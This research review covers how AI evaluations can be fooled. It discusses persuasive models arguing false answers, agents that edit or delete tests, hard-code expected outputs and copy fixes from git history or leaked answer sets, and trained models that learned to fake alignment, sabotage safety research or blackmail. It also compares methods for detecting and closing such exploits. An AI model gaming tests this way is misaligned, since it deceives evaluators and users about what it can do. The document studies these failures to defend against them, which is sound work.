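| Paid human | 78.0% (+7.8 points) | 62.4% (−7.8 points) |

Claude was the stronger persuader in both directions. But averaged across the two columns, quiz takers were right 68.8% of the time with Claude and 70.2% with a human, so neither kind of persuader made them more accurate overall than people who worked alone. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions, people were right 75.3% of the time without help, 83.6% when the model argued for the right answer, and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. The average with the model was 70.7%, lower than without help.

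Claude's style may explain part of its success. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often. Persuaders who used more of these words won more often. This is a correlation, though, and DeepSeek used them even more than Claude did but was less persuasive overall.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and people across studies. Results varied a great deal with the model, the topic and the format, and conversations were more persuasive than single messages.

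### Calculating the truth advantage

The truth advantage is how much more often a persuader convinces a judge when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. If t is its success rate with true claims and f its success rate with false ones, the truth advantage is

t − f.

Suppose persuader A convinces 90 of 100 people when arguing for the truth and 85 of 100 when arguing for a falsehood. Persuader B convinces 60 and 30, respectively. A is far more persuasive, but its truth advantage is only 5 points, compared with B's 30. If both argue for the truth half the time, the people A convinces are right 51% of the time (90 out of 175), and the people B convinces are right 67% of the time (60 out of 90).

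People's existing beliefs can distort this figure. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people working alone chose the right answer 70.2% of the time and the wrong one 29.8%, a difference of 40.4 points. People chose the right answer 82.4% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 44.9% of the time when Claude argued for that. The difference between those two rates is 37.5 points, which would look like a large truth advantage without the baseline for comparison.

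Truth may still have helped Claude persuade people. Without its arguments, people would have got 29.8% of the answers wrong and 70.2% right, so arguments for the truth had fewer answers to change. They corrected about 41% of the wrong answers (12.2 out of 29.8), while arguments for falsehoods turned about 22% of the right answers wrong (15.1 out of 70.2). But if people had been guessing, the wrong answers may have been easier to change. To find out, an experimenter has to record what each person believed, and how firmly, before the conversation.

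### Does a record of bad advice make an assistant less persuasive?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured the ability to persuade separately from being right in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor that argued for an assigned answer, and answered again after each conversation.

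In the first four conversations, the advisor built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers predicted that people would follow an advisor with a better record more often, that advisors would be more persuasive when arguing for the truth, and that this advantage would be larger for advisors people had less reason to trust.

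In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5. This table shows how often it won the participant over in the fifth conversation:

| Final question | Told the right answers? | Advisor always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
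| Participant confident and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

The advisor's record mattered only when participants learned the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Even with feedback, unsure participants followed the consistently wrong advisor 61% of the time.

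Some of those people would have changed their minds anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. For the unsure participants in the first experiment, it averaged 40%, so 61% is a smaller effect than it looks, though still clearly above chance. For the confident ones, it was about 3%. These participants had no money at stake, which may have made them easier to persuade than the quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' study.

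The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, and everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. GPT-5 won the final disagreement 90% of the time when it had a perfect record and 55% of the time when its record was mixed. For human advisors the difference was small (51% and 45%). The human advisors often explained even the right answers badly, and one claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

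The truth advantage was much less consistent than the researchers had predicted. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 won 76% of final disagreements when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood, a truth advantage of −6 points that could be due to chance. In the fourth, human advisors won 65% when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood, an advantage of 32 points. GPT-5 won 78% and 63%, an advantage of 15 points that fell just short of statistical significance.

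Pooling the conversations in which a model's record couldn't affect the comparison gives rates of 81% and 71%, a difference of 10 points. Almost all of that difference came from people who were already confident. The estimated advantage was about 1 point for someone who was 50% confident and 17 points for someone who was 90% confident. Confidence made people who were right harder to mislead, but people who were confidently wrong were nearly as easy to correct as those who were unsure. This offers limited reassurance because people tend to ask for advice when they are unsure. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

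The conversation also seems to matter. When the advisor only stated its answer in a one-line hint, true hints were no more persuasive than false ones.

Some of the models' truth advantage may come from their reluctance or inability to defend a falsehood. GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up its assigned position, almost always when that position was false. When it had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its ten-day size on day five, it conceded 54% of the time. When the researchers removed all conversations with concessions from the pooled comparison, the advantage shrank and was no longer quite statistically significant. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, but by then the researchers had dropped the sourdough question and several others that often led to concessions.

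A model's truth advantage is also hard to interpret because a model arguing for the truth is usually arguing for the answer it would have given itself. It may be better at defending its own view than at defending the truth, in which case it would be just as persuasive about its own mistakes. The results from human advisors are some evidence against this, since they argued for the truth about equally well whether or not they had originally answered the question correctly.

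### Debate and consultancy

If one persuader misleads a judge, a second might expose the mistake. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with 2023 models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story without seeing the story. The models advising the judge could read all of it.

In debate, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge then picked an answer. In consultancy, one model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. Both formats had the same 900-word limit, so neither gave the judge more to read.

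| Format | Human judges' accuracy | Language-model judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

These accuracies can be converted into truth advantages. In consultancy, the judge is right whenever a truthful consultant succeeds or an untruthful one fails, so accuracy is (t + 1 − f)/2 and the truth advantage is twice the accuracy minus 1. The truth advantage is 56 points in consultancy and 76 in debate for human judges, and 8 and 52 for language model judges. Part of this advantage again comes from prior belief, since human judges with no advice were right 60% of the time.

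Verified quotations from the story were the only evidence the judges could accept without trusting the models. A program checked each quotation against the text and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judges were told to trust only the verified ones. Without this check, a model could have made up a passage, as the trained models did in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues. A verified quotation can still mislead out of context, but in a debate the opponent can quote the lines around it.

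Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model, which also couldn't see the story, choose the most convincing. As the models became more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy.

This is partly because a consultant who always wins will convince the judge of right and wrong answers equally often, which leaves the judge's accuracy at 50%. In a debate, only one side can win, so each debater's extra persuasiveness offsets the other's. That alone would only stop accuracy from falling. Accuracy rose because the models improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

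Khan and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. They gave each debater one rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one. If the first is higher by g points, the judge's expected accuracy when the model debates a copy of itself is

1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)).

When the ratings are equal, the judge is right half the time. A difference of 200 points gives 76% accuracy, about that of the language-model judges.

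The experiments from 2025 and 2026 used a single persuader, which is closer to consultancy, but their results were worse. Human judges gained 18 points from consultancy in the study by Khan and colleagues, while quiz takers gained nothing on average from the persuaders in the study by Liu and colleagues. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, accuracy on the final question fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it. Verified quotations are a likely reason for the difference, though the tasks and judges also differed.

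Jones and colleagues suggest that stronger persuaders may have a smaller truth advantage, as Khan and colleagues found in consultancy. In Jones and colleagues' own comparison, the advantage was 15 points for GPT-5 and 32 for humans, which is consistent with this suggestion but could be due to chance. They recommend trying debate on factual questions like theirs, where the debaters would have no story to quote and the judge would need another way to check their claims.

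### Separating style from the model

Public rankings of models have a related problem on a much larger scale. On Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two answers to their own questions, and nobody has established which answers are correct. A model can gain votes with longer answers, headings, bold text and bullet points. Style control is a statistical method for estimating how much of a model's success comes from these features.

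The ranking starts from a regression in which each model has a strength, θ. If p is the chance that a user prefers model A's answer to model B's, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ_A − θ_B.

Style control adds a term for each feature of style. With length alone, the equation becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ_A − θ_B + γx,

where x measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ is the effect of length on votes. The regression estimates γ and all the strengths together. It can separate them because each model's answers vary in length and each model meets many opponents.

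Suppose A wins 64% of its votes against B, which is a log odds of 0.58. If 0.40 of this, most of A's lead, comes from its answers being longer, 0.18 remains, and A should win about 54% of votes between answers of the same length.

But style can have real value. A longer answer may include a step the user needed, and headings can make a complicated answer easier to follow. If better answers tend to be longer, the regression may attribute to length an improvement that came from the content. If half of the 0.40 in the example reflected useful detail, A's fair win rate would be about 59%, and style control would have removed part of A's real lead.

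Style control also corrects only for the features someone has chosen to measure. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, models that flattered people were more likely to win them over. A regression on length and formatting would count any votes won by flattery as part of the model's strength. Style control does not check whether an answer is true either, so a short, plain answer that is wrong but convincing keeps all its votes.

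## How can a test be built so that only solving the task earns the pass?

When a program scores the work, evaluators can change the test itself instead of using debate to expose bad arguments. They can make exploits easy to recognise or stop them from working. Both methods miss some unearned passes, and a test that is very hard to exploit may also reject good work.

### Tasks with no honest solution

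If a task can't be solved honestly, any agent that passes must have done something other than solve it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such tasks by altering the unit tests of existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For instance, if the right answer to a problem was 2, the altered test might accept only 3. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions over the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test.

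Some tasks had one wrong expected answer. Others kept the original test and added a contradictory one, so no consistent program could pass both. A language model wrote the alterations. For the 349 tasks taken from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers kept an alteration only if both the developers' real fix and the unrepaired code failed the new tests. They had no standard solutions for checking the other 103 tasks, which came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems.

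GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong answer, it passed only 2.9%. Agents mostly edited the tests or wrote special-case code for the tested cases. Unlike the agents in Thaman's experiments, they cheated more often on the easier tasks, perhaps because an agent has to understand a project before it can cheat on it.

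These rates measure an agent's propensity to exploit the test. Evaluators can't subtract them from an ordinary benchmark score, because the agent may solve an ordinary task honestly and not need an exploit. The design also misses exploits that fail. But the tasks take little work to create, since a model can generate them from existing benchmarks, and the design lets evaluators compare defences.

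Hiding the tests cut the exploit rate to almost zero but also lowered honest performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write special cases to pass them. Letting agents stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's exploit rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

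### Tests the agent never sees

Another approach is to let the agent work with one set of tests and score it on a second, hidden set. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did this with 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to an entire operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The measure is

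Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

Nearly every agent did well on the visible tests, but many did badly on the held-out ones. The gap tended to be larger for longer programs. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution was under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines.

In one run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex was supposed to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. It produced a lookup table of the expected outputs for the visible tests. The table passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Anyone who looked only at the final program would have underestimated what the agent could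 do.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues count the whole gap between the two scores as reward hacking, but they say this agent was not deliberately gaming the tests. The gap is better understood as a measure of unearned credit, whatever its cause. That would explain why weaker models had larger gaps, whereas in *ImpossibleBench* the more capable models generally cheated more.

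An agent can score higher on the visible tests than on the held-out ones even if it has never seen either. The researchers also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision using a different set of tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the held-out ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. Nobody used the visible tests to build it, so the 14.5-point gap must come from differences between the visible and held-out tests. Those differences may also inflate other gaps on this task.

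Adding tests of combined features to the visible set reduced the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points. The method also requires a detailed specification, a working reference program and two sets of tests for each task, and the experiments cost about $39,000 in model fees.

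### Comparing ways to catch an exploit

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways of detecting exploits: held-out tests, a language-model judge that reads the final code, and a check for changes to the test files. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 LiveCodeBench problems and let them read and edit the visible tests. People then reviewed the solutions that any of the methods had flagged.

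Nine of the problems were ambiguous, because the grader accepted only one of several valid answers or contained a wrong test. The agents rarely used exploits on the other 145:

| Agent | Exploits on clear problems | Partial methods on clear problems | Hard-coded answers on ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 of 145 | 1 of 145 | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 3 of 145 | 30 of 145 | 3 of 9 |
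| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 of 145 | 0 of 145 | 2 of 9 |

A program might solve small cases properly and guess zero for every large one. Gabor and colleagues consider this undesirable but don't count it as reward hacking, since it may be the agent's best effort. They also accept that hard-coding can be reasonable on an ambiguous problem if the rest of the program is correct. In one such problem, the grader accepts only one of an enormous number of right answers, so an honest agent has almost no chance of passing.

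Held-out tests were useful but unreliable. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Seven were exploits and three were partial methods, but four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other partial methods passed every test, including the held-out ones.

The check for file changes found six cases, all from Gemini. In five, the agent deleted the test files after passing, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it edited the testing program but still submitted a correct solution. The check therefore caught no unearned passes, and it can't detect hard-coded answers.

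The GPT-5 judge did best, missing two of the 12 confirmed exploits and raising three false alarms among 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code. Both misses were on problems with an incorrect test, which the judge couldn't see. The true number of misses may be higher because people checked only some of the solutions that no method had flagged.

Model judges catch a smaller share of exploits in larger programs. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini had two Claude models look for exploits in the *ImpossibleBench* transcripts, and the models caught 86% to 89% of those on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case they missed, the agent had justified code that contradicted the instructions as "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted this explanation.

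### Attacking a benchmark before release

All these methods respond to an agent exploiting the test, but designers can also attack a benchmark themselves before anyone relies on its scores. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark works, look for eight kinds of flaw and construct an attack. The attack must run through the benchmark's official software and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

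BenchJack attacked ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. It found 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or an entire benchmark. The most damaging were usually basic design choices, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment or trusting results that the agent could alter.

This shows that the benchmarks can be exploited, but not that models usually exploit them. BenchJack could study the scoring code and was trying to cheat, whereas a model normally sees only the task and is asked to solve it. Luo and colleagues confirmed far fewer exploits in most of the runs they audited. Designers would still want to know about these flaws before a model finds them.

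One round of repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks, but when BenchJack attacked again, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Those four had sounder designs, and three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10% on all of them and to zero on two. The other six probably need a redesign. Wang, Li and colleagues also provide a checklist of 30 questions that designers can use without running BenchJack.

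The loop used by Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, adds a check that honest work still passes. They first had three leading models look for shortcuts in 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the grader's code. The models found exploits in 323 of them, or 16%. The researchers then set up a repeating process with three agents:

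- The hacker tries to pass without doing the task.
- The fixer changes the grader to block any exploit the hacker finds.
- The solver attempts the task honestly, and the change is kept only if the solver passes.

In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors. Before Gemini 3 Flash repaired the benchmark, 62% of attacks based on published exploits succeeded, and afterwards none did. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the attacks, so a weaker model can help protect a test against a stronger one.

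However, the researchers recorded those attacks once and replayed them against each version of the grader. The result therefore shows that the recorded attacks stopped working, but not that a new attacker would fail. The loop's own hacker, which could read the grader's code, was still finding new exploits when the researchers stopped it. The results were more modest on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where the attack success rate fell from 50% to 39% with published exploits and from 39% to 17% without hints.

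### Separating the agent from the grader

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the loop, which first moves the grader out of the agent's reach by copying only the agent's output into a separate environment and scoring it there. This version also checks each repair more thoroughly. A reviewer looks for changes to what the task requires, known good solutions must still pass, and a solver with no hints must complete the task again.

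The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 passed 102 Terminal-Bench tasks when it worked honestly and when it was told to attack the grader. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much weaker model, had made the repairs.

| Version of the tests | Honest attempts | Attacks without the grader's code | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate grading | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
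| Separate grading and repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Separation alone stopped more than half of the attacks by a model that couldn't read the grader's code, without reducing honest success. It did little against a model that could read the code, because a grader that checks the wrong thing can be fooled from outside. Even after the repairs, 63.1% of the attacks by the model that could read the code succeeded, so evaluators have good reason to keep that code hidden.

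Zeng and colleagues also count more exploitable tasks than the earlier paper did. They find 409 of 1,860 (22%), including 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the earlier paper found 13. Both papers report 3,632 exploiting trajectories, so the increase may come from a different way of counting rather than from new attacks.

### Checking that a repair worked

The obvious way to check a repair is to replay the exploit that prompted it. If the replay no longer retrieves the protected information, the repair achieves what Luo and colleagues call "route closure". They distinguish this from "empirical channel closure", which requires that no fresh attempt reaches the information by any route.

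The distinction mattered in one of their three case studies, the SWE-bench Pro task where blocking a git command left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere. When the researchers replayed the command, it failed as intended, so by the usual standard the task was repaired. They learned of the copy only when one of seven fresh attempts found it.

The researchers deleted the copy and ran two models on the task again. One attempt passed legitimately, and none reached the protected material. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the deletion closed the loophole. If each attempt still had a one-in-seven chance of finding another copy, eight independent attempts would all miss it 29% of the time.

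A repair also has to change something that the testing software uses. In the Ansible task, the identifier of the developers' fix appeared in a settings field that the software ignored. Deleting the identifier would have looked like a repair but left the fix in the git history. The case studies cover only three tasks, so they can't show how often repairs fail in these ways.

### Clear rules and careful reading

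Evaluators can forbid some exploits that they can't easily prevent. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends stating every rule that the evaluator will enforce, and no others. CAISI's earlier rules for CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software vulnerabilities, banned looking up any further information, although human researchers would normally download the software's source code. They also didn't say that the agent had to use the assigned vulnerability, so GPT-4o could pass by flooding a server with data. Under the new rules, the agent may use the source code but not published exploits, and attacking by any route other than the assigned vulnerability counts as failure.

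The wording of instructions can greatly affect how often a model exploits the tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini tried a brief instruction to pass the tests without modifying them, and a longer one that told the agent to stop if a test was wrong. With the longer instruction, GPT-5's exploit rate on the contradictory LiveCodeBench problems fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%, so clear rules don't remove the need to close exploits. A low rate under strict instructions is also weak evidence of what the model would do for a user who gives brief ones.

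Someone still has to check that agents followed the rules. CAISI found that o4-mini had fitted its code to the tests on 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A person who read 20 of the 498 transcripts at random would have missed all five cases about 82% of the time. CAISI therefore has several language models read every transcript and gives them the intended solution, with examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. It advises starting with model reviewers that flag too much, then having people check the flagged cases and narrow the criteria. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a later guide to building and checking such tools, written with AISI and other evaluators.

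Reading transcripts also reveals exploits that failed. CAISI reports that several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified. This never worked, because the benchmark restores the original tests before grading, but the attempts are still evidence of the models' propensity to cheat.

### The price of strictness

A stricter grader may reject good work. After Zhong, Segal and colleagues repaired the 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the agent had to debug a program that fits a statistical model. To stop agents from faking a successful result, the fixer compared part of the calculation with a reference solution. This check also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different method.

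Whether such a repair is worthwhile depends on how often models attack the test. Suppose 10 of 100 runs are attacks and 90 are honest, and both succeed at the rates in that experiment. The repairs would prevent about two exploited passes and cause about ten honest runs to fail. If both kinds of error matter equally, the repairs are worthwhile only when at least a third of the runs are attacks. For the later method, with Opus 5 as the attacker, that threshold is about 3%, because honest success fell by only 1.9 points.

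The final repaired KernelBench grader blocked every recorded attack, but it also rejected every honest solution in the evaluation because it had disabled a standard way of submitting code. The researchers missed this because, to save time, they had checked the repairs against a single reference solution, which didn't submit code that way, instead of having a model solve the tasks. After they relaxed two of the defences, 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions passed, and the recorded attacks still failed.

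Strict limits can also make a test less like real work. Programmers can usually run their tests and look things up online, so a model working without either may do worse than it would for a user. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline but allows package installation and certain websites in hacking tests. An evaluator who wants to measure how well an agent works with ordinary tools may have to allow that access and rely on reading transcripts to catch cheating.

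Some tasks can't be fixed by changing the grader. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. From inside the test environment, the result looks the same as deleting the file, so the grader can't distinguish the two. The designers would have to rebuild the environment or drop the task.

In other cases, the repair works, but no model can then pass the task. The robot-reconstruction task came close to this, with one honest pass in nine attempts after the researchers cut off network access. When a repaired task has no honest passes, Luo and colleagues call it sealed but not yet validated for reuse, even if the reference solution still gets full credit. The task may be too hard for current models, or the repair may have removed something that an honest agent needs. Until a person or a model solves the repaired task, failing it is poor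 evidence that a model lacks the ability.

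## What does each kind of success predict?

People use test scores to predict whether a model will fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet, whether its work will be good enough to use, and how it will behave outside the test. Clean passes, exploited passes and persuasive wrong answers support different predictions, and researchers have tested only some of those predictions directly.

### Performance without the exploit

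Closing an exploit and running the same model again is the most direct way to find out what the exploited score predicts. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, did this at Scale AI with three search agents made by Perplexity. One of the tests was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test on Hugging Face that included the answers. One agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the published one and submitted the published one.

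When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the questions with leaked answers fell by about 15%. NIST repeats this figure without mentioning that it applies only to those questions. Even if the figure means 15 percentage points, the leak raised the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point. Other websites may have leaked answers too, since scores also fell when the agents could see only pages published before the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for several kinds of leak on six benchmarks and found that they inflated scores by up to 4%.

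On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, one agent, Sonar Deep Research, was less accurate on questions with leaked answers when it was run again with Hugging Face blocked. This suggests that the leaks had helped it. The effect didn't show up in a simpler comparison, where the agents did no better on the leaked questions than on the rest.

Exploits can inflate scores much more on software tests. Jain ran models on two versions of SWE-bench under the usual conditions, then again without the git history and with internet access only for installing packages.

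| Model | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% → 73.0% | 91.2% → 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% → 54.0% | 79.2% → 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fell by less than 1 point | 76.3% → 76.1% |

A model that audited the SWE-bench Pro runs found that Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its passes. Those passes made up about 55 points of its 87.1% score, yet the score fell by only 14.1 points. If the model's other results stayed the same, the share of looked-up tasks that it could still solve was about

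1 − 14.1/54.9 = 0.74.

This is close to the 0.73 for Opus 4.6 on the 11 BrowseComp questions with leaked answers, but it comes from roughly 400 passes. It is also almost the same as Opus 4.8's 73.0% success rate on the whole sealed benchmark, so knowing that the model had passed a task by looking up the fix gave almost no information about whether it could solve that task. The roughly one in four of these tasks that it couldn't solve resemble the passes that Fable 5.1 lost when it stopped exploiting SWE-bench Pro, which Luo and colleagues reported.

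The true figure may be higher than 0.74, because blocking the internet also stops an agent from reading documentation, and Opus 4.8 may have failed some tasks that it would otherwise have passed honestly.

Closing the exploits also changed the models' ranking. Among the 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort that Jain lists for SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth to last, while Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from fifteenth to eighth. With both models at their highest settings, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. Some of the smaller changes could be chance. Cursor uses its own private benchmark and has an interest in showing the weaknesses of public ones, but it also had good reason not to publish such a poor result for Composer, its own model.

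The sealed scores are probably the better guide to how a model will do on a new bug, because a new bug has no published fix. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce an old bug in the program jq, using the copy already installed on the computer. The bug didn't appear because that copy was newer than the fix. The agent realised that someone had already solved the problem and began searching for the solution. It wouldn't get this clue when working on a user's unsolved bug.

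A score that rises on only one benchmark can be a warning sign. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a coding model whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, but its scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly. Poolside found that the model was taking the reference solutions from the git history.

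### Do clean passes predict useful work?

A model can fix a bug without any exploit and still write code that the project would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, from three open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

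The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had previously accepted. They would have accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the rate was on average 24.2 points lower than the model's score from the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

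If A is the average share of issues on which the models passed the tests, and M the share on which maintainers would have accepted their patch, then

A − M = 34.9 and A − M/0.68 = 24.2.

Solving these gives A of about 58% and M of about 23%, so the maintainers would have accepted about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human fixes.

Some of the rejected patches were badly written or didn't follow the project's standards. Some broke other parts of the software or failed to fix the reported problem. A patch with poor style can still show that a model can fix the bug, and the models couldn't revise their work after feedback, which human developers normally can. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of these problems, so it doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

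The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gap may be different for current models. METR also didn't separate clean passes from exploited ones. This could have made the gap look smaller, because a model that copies the developers' own fix submits code the project has already accepted. Having maintainers review patches for old bugs therefore doesn't protect against leaked answers.

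Weak tests probably explain some of the patches that passed without fixing the problem. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) checked 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that 28.5% had tests that would accept an incorrect patch. Models passed these tasks 14.1 percentage points more often than other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. The tasks may have been easier in ways the ratings missed, but we would also expect this difference if incorrect patches were passing.

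Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. This seems to have been less common in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests and found valid patches for only one of 27 issues.

### Training models to exploit tests

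An exploited pass might also predict other kinds of misbehavior by the model. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a model to use exploits and then test it in different situations.

*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* reported in 2024 that models trained to exploit some flaws sometimes exploited flaws in unfamiliar settings. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after models learned exploits that would do little harm, they became much more likely to use exploits that would do serious harm.

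In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of exploits in harmless tasks and found that the models also became misaligned in other ways. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues consider the tasks in that study "toyish and unrealistic".

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used more realistic tasks from Anthropic's training. They told models about exploits, either in the models' instructions or through specially written documents, then trained them on coding tasks where the exploits worked. The models that learned to use the exploits also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, according to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026).

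Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, as in *ImpossibleBench*, and told the model about exploits such as ending the program before any test ran. They then measured misalignment in simulated conversations and two workplace scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In the other, it could expand its role by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules.

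The model became more misaligned as it learned to use the exploits. This didn't happen in training runs where it never learned them.

Telling the model that exploits were allowed changed the result. When its training instructions included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", it still learned the exploits, but afterwards it was about as well aligned as models that had never learned them. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same effect, which researchers call inoculation prompting. A likely reason is that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. Rewarding a model for cheating may therefore lead it to behave badly in other ways, unless it has been given permission and is just following instructions when it uses the exploits.

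Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this attitude before training. They trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented exploits as useful to developers for finding flaws. The model then spoke favourably about exploits, even when challenged. But after it learned to use them, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs with neither the documents nor permission. The model's stated views about exploits predicted poorly how training on them would affect it.

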